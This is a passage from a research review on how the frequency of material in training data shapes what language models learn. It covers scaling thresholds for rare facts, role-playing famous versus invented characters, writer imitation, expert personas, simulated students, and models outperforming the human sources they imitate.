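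Every batch of training text adjusts the network's parameters. A small network never fully learns the common tasks, so text from those tasks keeps making large adjustments, which overwrite what the network learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. Once a larger network has learned the common tasks, they hardly change its parameters, so what it learns from rare examples can build up. The OLMo experiments described earlier found that the gain from each exposure fades with further training. On this account, the gain fades more slowly in larger models because less of the other text changes the same parameters.

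Huang and colleagues tested this account by training OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens. In one, the model had to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. In the other, it had to add two tokens, with sums wrapping around as on a clock. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies. They also answered correctly for pairs they had not trained on, so they had learned the rules as well as the examples.

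In a further test, the team kept the total number of examples fixed but delivered them in clumps, such as 100 examples every 100 batches. The longer the gap between clumps, the worse the models learned the task. The team also compared the adjustments that ordinary text made to a model with those the task required. The two often conflicted in a model with 20 million parameters but barely affected each other in one with a billion.

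In this theory, complexity has much the same effect as rarity. A network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much of the task the feature accounts for. A complicated task's value is split among many features, and each needs enough utility on its own to be kept. A skill that is both rare and complicated, as an exceptional agent's skills might be, would therefore be among the last that models learn directly from examples as they get larger.

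More training doesn't always help a small model catch up. The usual scaling formula for the penalty is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the amount of training text and the other symbols are constants. Unlimited text removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, which only a larger model can reduce. Huang and colleagues note that such formulas may not hold at the extremes, and they did not test very large models or extremely rare tasks. They also suggest that adding more examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than enlarging the model.

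### A threshold that moves with size

If small networks cannot retain rare material, there should be a size at which a model begins to learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for this size using 320,000 biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of web text and biographies, with the biographies making up 10–40% of the tokens. They then asked each model to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

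For each share of biographies in the training text, the smaller models recalled almost nothing. Past a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and the smaller the share, the larger the model had to be. Accuracy also rose sharply when the share increased and the model size stayed the same. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies scored close to zero when they made up 30% of the text and 80% when they made up 40%.

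Training for longer barely helped. With the share at 20%, training a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long exposed it to each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where little other text competed for the model's capacity, a thousand exposures had been enough.

Gu and colleagues compare the network to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for the space they fill. Storing one more bit about a person lowers the average penalty by roughly f, the frequency with which that fact comes up. Using the same bit for web text lowers the penalty by an amount that depends on how much the network already knows. If the penalty on web text is C + A·M^−a for a network of capacity M, the gain from one more unit of capacity is the slope of that curve. The fact is worth storing only if

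f > a·A·M^−(1+a)

The threshold frequency therefore falls as M^−(1+a), the same rule the quantization model gives. This derivation doesn't require skills to come in equal units, but it assumes that the network uses its capacity as well as possible and that the web text contains no information about the facts.

To test the exponent, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with widely varying frequencies and mixed them into the text, making up 1% of it. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The table shows this result and the other estimates as the effect of a tenfold increase in model size.

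| Source of the estimate | Exponent (1 + a) | How much rarer a tenfold larger model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, from Pythia's scaling curve | 1.083 | 12 times |
| Michaud and colleagues, from groups of similar predictions | 1.24 | 17 times |
| Gu and colleagues, predicted from the penalty on web text | 1.283 | 19 times |
| Gu and colleagues, measured on biographies | 1.152 | 14 times |

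Only the last row is based on an observed shift in a threshold, and it concerns uniform facts about invented people. Gu and colleagues also tested released models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. Here too, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The popularity threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, though the exponent varied between families.

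The same sudden onset appeared when models learned a simple skill, finding the slope between two points. The researchers took a corpus of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of this skill. They trained models on a mix of this corpus and web text, then tested them on new, randomly generated questions. Accuracy again stayed low until the model or the share of mathematics in the mix was large enough.

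These thresholds are compatible with the gradual BLOOM curve. Facts differ in how hard they are to learn and how often they occur, so an average over thousands of them can rise smoothly even if each has its own threshold. For this reason, Gu and colleagues expect sudden transitions to be less visible in varied collections such as Wikipedia.

Near the threshold, small changes to the data can greatly change what a model learns. When the researchers discarded 44% of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest more often, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to about 40%. When they discarded only 37.5%, accuracy was near zero. A developer with a small model might similarly do better to teach it a few unusual characters well than to include a little about many. A developer who experiments on a small model may also wrongly conclude that some rare material has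 no effect, since a larger model trained on the same text could be above the threshold.

### Obscure papers in very large models

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed, were accurate and were relevant. They did not know how often each topic appeared in the training data, so they used the number of scholarly works on it instead. Across 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, size accounted for 42% of the variation in the quality of the references, and the number of works on the topic accounted for another 18%.

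The papers named by the larger models were also more obscure. The real papers named by Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. A model fifty times larger named papers cited about a third as often, a much smaller change than the table above would suggest. But the models were free to name famous papers, and the median paper a model names is much better known than the most obscure one it can recall. Citation counts are also only a rough guide to how often a paper's details appear in the training text.

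DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model whose size Smith and colleagues knew, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with just 32 works. They estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 through size alone would take tens of trillions of parameters. The quadrillion-parameter forecast based on BLOOM is a reason for caution about such estimates, and this study is also correlational. Still, it suggests that rarity matters even in some of the largest models when they answer from memory.

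### When a relation takes a simple form

Frequency also affects how a model represents what it knows. Suppose a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Between the name and the answer lie many layers of complicated calculation. For some relations, though, a single linear formula reproduces the result for almost every musician:

o ≈ W·s + b

where s is the model's internal state for the musician and o is its state just before it names the instrument. W (a table of numbers) and b (a list of numbers) stay the same for every musician.

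Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined when such formulas exist. They fitted one to each of about two dozen factual relations, using eight examples per relation. They tested each formula by using it to edit the state for one subject, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of these edits worked. They then counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training text.

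Relations reliably reached that standard once their subject-object pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached the count early or late in training. How well the edits worked correlated more strongly with how often the pairs occurred together (r = 0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred. OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many occurrences as OLMo-1B, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

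A model can know a relation well without representing it this way. When the prompt included five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The edits worked only 44% of the time for this relation. A thousand occurrences is therefore closer to the point at which a relation becomes regular enough for researchers to edit it with one formula, and recall can take far fewer. Character traits can also correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, but Merullo and colleagues tested only factual relations, so a trait may need many more or many fewer occurrences.

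### More text around the same rare word

Developers usually enlarge the corpus along with the model, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. In the quantization model, a unit needs some minimum number of training examples, τ. In a corpus of D examples, the rarest learnable unit satisfies D·pₙ = τ, where pₙ is the unit's share of the text. Ten times as much text therefore lets a model learn a unit one-tenth as common, because that unit still occurs τ times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills, so the number of skills a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text. If a developer enlarges only the model, the text eventually becomes the limit.

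The minimum may also depend on the rest of the corpus. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 10 million words with models of the same designs trained on 100 million, all with roughly 125 million parameters. The test swaps two equally rare words between sentences and checks whether the model gives the original sentences a higher probability. To illustrate with common words, a model should prefer "The cat is sleeping on the mat" to "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Other versions test grammar, such as whether a plural noun goes with a plural verb.

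Models trained on the larger corpus did better on rare words that had occurred the same number of times. A word that occurs eight times makes up a tenth as much of a corpus ten times as large, so these models should have done worse if only the word's share of the text mattered. Algayres and colleagues think that the additional text helps models use the context around a rare word better. A model that has learned more about sleeping and mats can learn more from a single sentence about an unfamiliar animal sleeping on a mat. It may also process the test sentences better, which would raise its score even if it had learned no more about the rare word.

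Both groups of models still did worse on rare words. Average accuracy fell by 21 points from the most common words to the rarest with the small corpus, and by 16 points with the large one. Accuracy was above chance even for words seen only once, perhaps because they contained familiar pieces. Putting one training sentence containing the rare word in front of the test sentence raised scores on the meanings of the rarest words by about five points, but lowered scores on more common words and on grammar.

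The extra text helped here, whereas web text crowded out the biographies in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. This is probably because ordinary English contains a lot of evidence about how to use an unfamiliar noun but none about an invented person's birthday. Transfer between languages also showed both help and competition. Text about other people should help a model play a rare kind of agent to the extent that those people share the agent's knowledge and methods. However, the LongTail-Swap corpora are tiny by current standards, and the researchers do not know whether the benefit continues at larger scales.

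A recent result on when models learn is less clearly relevant to rarity. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models trained on web pages collected in different years, from 2017 to 2024. They scored 16,239 test questions by how much the probability of the question and its answer varied between these models, then followed six other models through training. At the start, these six models did about equally well on questions with high and low variation. By the end, they did better on the high-variation questions in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points.

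This result is weak evidence about rare material. Variation between years may be a sign of patchy coverage, and if it is, the result suggests that models learn unevenly covered material late. But Su and colleagues stress that their score does not measure how common something is. One high-variation question, for example, is about how to tell when baked goods are done, which is not an obscure topic. The advantage also shrank to 1.4 points when they allowed for several measures of difficulty.

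### Where a larger model stops helping

Suppose the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured held for much larger models and for whole characters, which nobody has shown. A model a hundred times larger could then learn characters about 200 times rarer. It would need 50,000 tokens about a character, about half a novel, where the smaller model needed ten million. Another hundredfold increase would lower the requirement to about 250 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. Well before that point, the text would contain too little information about the character, and more parameters could not make up for it.

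Arbitrary facts that never appear in the training data are the clearest case of a limit that model size does not remove. The minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues proved for birthdays does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model may remember more of the birthdays it has seen once, but it has no way to know one it has never seen.

Skills are different because a model can sometimes build a missing one from others. A larger model should have more of the parts, since it learns rarer ones and retains them better. But the experiments on combining skills found that models can know every part of a task and still fail to combine them, so a larger model may still fail. These studies tested models on birthdays, citations, rare words and small calculations, which a program can count in a corpus or insert at a chosen rate. They did not test models playing characters. A larger model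 may know more of what a master smuggler knows, but these results don't show whether it also plans better when playing one.

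## Well-known and little-known characters

Sherlock Holmes appears in far more text than the detective of a forgotten novel. If rarity limits how well a model plays a character, a model should play Holmes better than the other detective. Researchers can seldom count the documents about a character, so they usually use fame as a proxy. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this proxy. The frequency of a person, place or product in OLMo's open training text correlates strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia.

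### Hiding a character's name

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, suspected that models do well on role-playing tests partly because their training data covered the characters. A typical prompt includes a written profile, but the character's name also lets the model draw on that training data. Peng and Chen replaced the name with "anonymous character" throughout the prompt and left other people's names unchanged. They put the real name back into the replies before grading.

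The experiments used two benchmarks, CharacterEval and RoleAgentBench. CharacterEval has 8,032 questions for 77 characters, all in Chinese, and a model trained for the purpose scores each reply from 1 to 5. RoleAgentBench has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. GPT-4o mini compares two replies in both orders, and a reply wins only if it is judged better both times. The table gives CharacterEval's average score for consistency with the character, which covers knowledge, behaviour and manner of speaking.

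| Model | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

According to the paper's abstract, hiding names degrades performance. On this measure, only GPT-4o got significantly worse, by less than a tenth of a point. The effect is probably small but general, since GPT-4o's scores fell slightly on all 12 of the benchmark's measures and Gemini's on 11. GPT-4o's score fell most for portraying the character's behaviour (from 2.839 to 2.607) and barely changed for the accuracy of its knowledge. On RoleAgentBench, replies written with the name consistently won more often than replies written without it.

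Peng and Chen then tried to improve the anonymous portrayals by adding a personality type. In one version, the model took a 60-question personality test in character, and they added the resulting four-letter code, such as INTJ, to the prompt with an explanation of the letters. GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 2.801 to 2.975 on the 43 characters tested. Gemini's rose only from 3.254 to 3.282, and Llama's fell from 2.898 to 2.887.

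The model had inferred the personality type from a profile it already had, so the type added no new facts about the character. GPT-4o apparently had the information but wasn't using it. With the type included, its replies were livelier, and their score for variety of expression rose from 2.020 to 2.938, but its knowledge of the character was no more accurate. Two psychology graduate students who compared Gemini's replies for five Harry Potter characters also preferred those written with a personality type.

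Hiding a name is only a proxy for rarity, because Harry Potter is just as common in the training text when the prompt leaves out his name. The name is strong evidence of who is speaking, but Peng and Chen acknowledge that the rest of the prompt may still identify the character. In one of their examples, the anonymous character is Draco Malfoy, and the reply includes sneers at Potter, Longbottom and Gryffindor. With an obscure character, the model would have no such details from training to draw on.

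### Obscure and invented characters

Little-read novels are a closer test. In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can follow a character's development through a book. They asked the same question at several points in the story. One example was how Harry Potter would respond if a former bully asked for help. He should refuse early in the series and accept later. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 100 against reference answers.

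The main test used five well-known books, including *Anna Karenina* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The study also included two Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*. Readers download each of these from Project Gutenberg just over a thousand times a month, compared with about 81,000 times for *Monte Cristo*. In one condition, the model received only the character's identity and the chapter. In another, it also received a written account of how the character had changed up to that point.

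| Model | Well-known books, no account | Little-read books, no account | Well-known books, with account | Little-read books, with account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 39.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.9 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.4 | 49.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |

Without the account, all four models scored one to four points lower on the little-read books than on the well-known ones. With it, three of them scored slightly higher on the little-read books. Within the well-known books, the account also helped supporting characters a little more than central ones, as one would expect if it makes up for weaker memories. The comparison between the two sets of books is rough because the questions differ, human readers checked only those for the well-known books, and even a neglected Victorian novel probably has summaries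 and criticism online.

A newly invented character does not appear in pretraining text. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 characters from famous films, dramas and animations with 102 new ones. They gave both groups profiles in the same format, averaging roughly 550 to 620 words. Five open models played the characters in interviews, which were scored out of 5, and in group scenes of 18 turns.

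Fame made almost no difference. In the interviews, famous characters scored at most 0.07 points higher. In the group scenes, all five models scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with the invented characters, though the difference was significant for only one model. Swapping the personal details between famous and invented profiles changed little either. (Whether a character was moral or immoral mattered far more.)

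Jun and colleagues warn that fame may matter more when the profile is short or poor. The invented characters are also likely to be new examples of familiar types, because one language model wrote stories about them and another summarised the stories into profiles. Still, a model can evidently portray an individual it has never encountered if somebody can describe that person well, so there is no minimum number of exposures to a particular person.

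All these scores measure fidelity to the character. When a model plays a detective, for example, a judge decides whether it sounds and behaves like the detective in the profile, but no one tests whether it can solve a murder.

### Imitating writers

Imitating a fine novelist requires writing well, so it tests competence as well as fidelity. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The models and the writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both were given the same instructions, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen in the passage.

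The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only these instructions. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them, and the writers never judged their own work. The table shows the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI passage, converted from the study's odds ratios.

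| Readers and AI version | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted models | 29% | 27% |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% |
| General readers, prompted models | 51% | 57% |
| General readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 80% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also found that expert readers preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, and that fine-tuning reversed this.

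Chakrabarty and colleagues report that imitating each author cost $25 to $276, all but $3 of it for training at $25 per million tokens. That implies roughly 1 to 11 million training tokens per author, with a median of about 3 million, possibly counting repeated passes over the same books. Within this range, imitations trained on more text were no more popular.

The prompted models had probably read a good deal by and about these authors, since developers train on huge collections of books. Expert readers still judged the imitations poor, so frequent exposure did not guarantee a faithful portrayal. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before the models were fine-tuned, the trained writers tended to reject the passages that looked most like AI text, partly because these were full of clichés. The assistant's own writing habits seem to explain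 much of the poor imitation.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 everyday writers. The models received five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what to write next, and programs that identify authors by their style checked the results. The models partly captured individual styles in news articles and emails, but did much worse on blogs and forum posts, where they defaulted to a generic tone. Giving them more samples helped little.

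Prompting also failed with the famous novelists, at least in the judgment of trained writers, and Wang and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, so their results don't show that obscure people are harder to imitate than famous ones. Few ordinary people have written even a million tokens, which is about ten novels. A shortage of text may therefore limit imitation where an individual's exact voice matters, and a written description may not make up for it as well as it did for the characters in novels.

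### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many users begin a prompt with a phrase such as "You are an expert in physics". If a persona came with its own skills, this should help the model solve physics problems. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Principled Personas* by comparing how nine open models performed with and without a persona on 27 sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics.

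Expert roles made no significant difference or helped somewhat on 78–100% of the question sets, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most. When it played experts in a focused area, such as ancient history, it improved on 37% of the sets and got worse on none.

The researchers also varied how specialised the expert was. This is a small test of rarity, because an expert on Minoan civilisation is a much rarer character than an expert on history. The specialist should do worse if rare personas are less competent, and better on questions about Minoan Crete if expertise comes with the persona. Neither pattern held consistently. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the sets when it played narrow specialists and better on half as many, while Llama-3.1-70B did not get significantly worse at any level of specialisation. A persona's level of education also had inconsistent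 effects.

Irrelevant details in a persona sometimes reduced accuracy more than a badly chosen expert persona did. When the researchers gave the models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. They reported the most harmful name or colour for each set of questions, so a typical detail would do less damage. A favourite colour cannot remove a model's knowledge of chemistry, so a persona can evidently interfere with a model's use of an ability it still has. Instructions meant to prevent this worked only for the largest models.

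*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at longer answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, both without a role and with different roles, including one where a system chose the most suitable of 38 experts for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5.

| Measure | No role | Chosen expert role |
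|---|---|---|
| Average of all six measures | 4.390 | 4.382 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 |

The expert roles produced longer answers with more technical terms and caveats. These answers scored slightly higher when the user wanted advice (4.403 against 4.376) and lower when the user wanted a concept explained (4.319 against 4.435). So the model sounded more like an expert without being right more often. Some of the gain in depth may also reflect automated judges' known bias toward longer answers.

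### Playing people who know less

A language model asked to play someone less able than itself, such as a struggling pupil, often performs too well. This suggests that a persona doesn't always come with its own level of competence. Yuan and others call this the "competence paradox" in a 2026 paper on simulated students. In Yang and colleagues' summary of that paper, the model's habits of reasoning well and being helpful override the description of a pupil who knows only part of the material.

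In the Norwegian reading test described earlier, models told to answer as fifth-graders scored above 95%. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* also compared how scores were spread across pupils. Random guessing came closer to the real spread than any of the prompted models did, even though it got only 38% of the questions right, far fewer than the pupils did. Greater ability made the imitation worse, with Gemini 3.7 Flash scoring 98.5% and the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 97.2%. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Models prompted to play students with various gaps in their knowledge stayed within 14 percentage points of the ceiling on SAT algebra questions, however weak the student was supposed to be.

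More detailed profiles do not fully solve the problem. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines simulated pupils that teachers talk to for practice. Each pupil's profile listed what the pupil knew and which misconceptions it had to keep. The study covers 130 conversations in which human annotators had found at least one departure from the profile. In a subtraction lesson, 67% of the departures showed knowledge or methods that the pupil should have lacked, compared with 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson. In another 8–12%, the pupil recognised its own misconception or learned something when it should not have. How often pupils depart from their profiles overall is unclear, because the study included only conversations with a departure.

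Xu and colleagues then recreated moments when GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge. In the subtraction lesson, the model did so again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70–90% of the time when also given some form of the earlier conversation. In the science lesson, the rate rose from 22% to 33–47%. Testing one question at a time would therefore understate the problem.

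More capable models generally slipped less in these lessons but were less realistic in the reading test. The instructions may explain the difference. A profile that lists a pupil's misconceptions specifies exactly which mistakes to make, and stronger models tend to follow detailed instructions better. The reading prompt stated only that the pupil might not always answer correctly, so the model had to infer which questions a ten-year-old would miss.

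Extra reasoning has mixed effects. In conversation, GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more often at high reasoning effort than with reasoning off. But in Zhang's scenes where a character can't understand what others are saying, more reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's use of the hidden content from 26 percentage points above the guessing rate to 3. Success in these scenes can also depend on the prompt's layout. In one version of the prompt, Gemma-4-31B never used speech its character could not hear, but it used such speech at 62 points above the guessing rate when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information.

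The leaked knowledge affects what characters do as well as what they say. When four open models chose where a character would search for an object, changing a fact the character could not have known shifted the models' choices by 49 to 63 percentage points. The character was better at finding things than it should have been, because the model used information the character didn't have.

The more reliable remedies limit what the model can use. The Norwegian researchers made the model note down a few statements from the text and then answer from those notes alone, which brought its scores closer to those of real pupils. In the algebra study, a separate program used a map of the student's knowledge to randomly choose which questions the student would get right. Training on real people's mistakes can also help, as it does for the chess network Maia2.

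### The model's competence and the persona's

This evidence suggests that most of the competence belongs to the model as a whole. Expert roles add little to accuracy, weak roles reduce it little, and when a character's ability doesn't fit the role, it is usually too high. If each persona had its own skills, learned only from text about similar people, the model should have performed at a fifth-grader's level when playing one.

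The persona still affects how much of that competence the model uses. Mentioning a favourite colour can lower the model's score, and mentioning a four-letter personality type made GPT-4o act on a profile it had already read. The persona also sets the model's aims. A cautious doctor and a reckless one may know the same pharmacology but prescribe different doses, and someone judging the results would call one of them less competent.

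Another possible explanation for the weak effect of expert roles is that post-training has already selected a knowledgeable persona. Post-training also rewards correct answers, which would make it hard for the Assistant to play a poor student even if its base model could do so easily. Nearly all the models in these studies had been post-trained. Base models lack this training, so their competence may depend much more on the persona, for example when they continue an essay by a weak student.

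The studies of expert roles also used common kinds of expert and questions with known or easily judged answers. To test the effect of rarity directly, a researcher could give a model the same difficult tasks in the roles of famous, obscure and invented experts, with equally detailed profiles, and count how many it completes in each role. Jun and colleagues came close to this design, but they scored how well the model acted the role rather than how many tasks it completed.

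## Agents more skilled than anyone in the training data

Nobody has ever written as a strategist who outthinks every living person, so such an agent has a pretraining frequency of zero among human authors. There is a simple argument that a model trained only to predict text could never play this agent. Training rewards the model for predicting what people actually wrote, including their mistakes. If a chess player always loses a queen in a certain position, the best prediction is that the player will lose it again. A perfect imitator of human players should therefore play no better than they do.

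One weakness in this argument is that people don't think up everything they post. The web holds many games between chess engines, which no human can beat, and a model needs engine-level skill to predict those games well. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes earlier networks that learned from positions annotated by Stockfish, a leading engine, and reached grandmaster level without searching ahead.

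Text also records a world that its writers don't fully understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 1500s, he noted the position of Mars night after night, but he never found the laws of its motion. A model trained to predict his next entry would do best if it worked out those laws. The page offers this only as a point of principle, and adds that language models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so training won't necessarily find the laws even if they would improve prediction.

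In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) derived five ways in which an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. It can average away the noise in their answers. Because people mostly write about what they know, it can draw on specialists and answer questions about insects as an entomologist would. It can combine what different people know, and it can start from better assumptions than they do. It can also use tacit knowledge, meaning judgements that people can make but can't explain. For example, most people judge summaries better than they write them. Models trained on human ratings produced summaries that readers preferred to human ones 70% of the time, though Cunningham notes that the human writers may have had different goals.

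Cunningham also distinguishes "strong" from "super-strong" superhuman performance. A strong model has a smaller average error than the best single person, while a super-strong model does better on each question than whichever person is best at that question. Averaging and specialisation can make a model strong. For example, no individual can equal the overall performance of a model that matches the best lawyer on law and the best doctor on medicine, but someone can still equal it on any one question. Super-strong performance needs one of the other three mechanisms, and in 2023 Cunningham could not find a clear example of it.

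### When the most common answer is right

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the averaging case mathematically. They use "transcendence" for an imitating model that outperforms every source it learned from. Suppose there are k experts, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). ("Expert" here means any source, however weak.) A randomly chosen expert answers each question in the training data. With unlimited data, a network learns the mixture

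f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

If the network samples from these probabilities as they stand, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores:

score(f̄) = (1/k) Σ score(fᵢ) ≤ score of the best expert

An average can't exceed its largest member, so under these conditions the simple argument is correct.

The result depends on the sampling temperature, τ. A common way to apply it is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale them to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the network gives its most probable answer every time, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that the network outperforms the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always giving its most probable answer.

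Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, each makes a characteristic mistake that the other two don't. A network that matches the mixture of their moves gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. At a temperature of 1, the network plays the best move as often as the players do. If it always plays the most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

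Now suppose one player in a hundred always plays the best move, while the other 99 all make the same mistake. The best move then has a probability of 1% and the mistake has 99%.

| Temperature | Right, three players with different mistakes | Right, one player in 100 knows the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | almost never |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Best single player | 40% | 100% |

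With the hundred players, the network has learned the right move and the exact share of players who know it, but a low temperature stops it from ever playing that move. Frequency can therefore limit competence even when the model has learned the skill from its training text.

Rarity alone does not cause the failure. Suppose the 99 players choose at random among 30 legal moves. Each wrong move has a 3.3% probability and the right one has 4.3%, so the right move gets the most votes even though only one player knows it. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which each expert is right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere. The right answer wins the vote as long as it is more common than any single mistake.

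But the example assumes unlimited data. In a hundred recorded games from that position, about four players would choose the right move and about three would choose each wrong one. Chance could easily make a wrong move more common than the right one. A model needs thousands of examples to detect such a small difference reliably, unless it can learn from similar positions.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

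To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess. Each network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text listed each game's moves and result, but not the board, the players' ratings or the rules. To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

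At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 is not like an erratic player rated 2000. In their explanation, the stronger players mostly share the same weaknesses, as in the example of the 99 players who share a mistake. They found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the data with the higher cutoffs, which supports this explanation. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

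The improvement came mainly from avoiding bad moves at important moments. In 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five points in some positions. The network played like a steadier amateur, choosing Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors like this is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

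Averaging should work the same way for other agents. A model could run a smuggling operation with fewer careless mistakes than any real smuggler, because different smugglers are careless about different things. But if nearly all smugglers misunderstand how customs officers choose which containers to open, averaging would preserve the misunderstanding.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each with a large network of facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Simulated experts, each with their own true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs.

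Denoising, the averaging that worked in chess, also worked in an experiment with 100 experts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. A small model trained on these experts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, because about 20 experts agreed on each true fact while the other 80 were spread across many false answers. At a temperature of 1, the model was right only about as often as a single expert.

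Skill selection concerns whose knowledge the model uses to answer a question, so it can happen without a change of persona. It relies on people writing mostly about what they know. In this test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas, and wrote more about those areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved further as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

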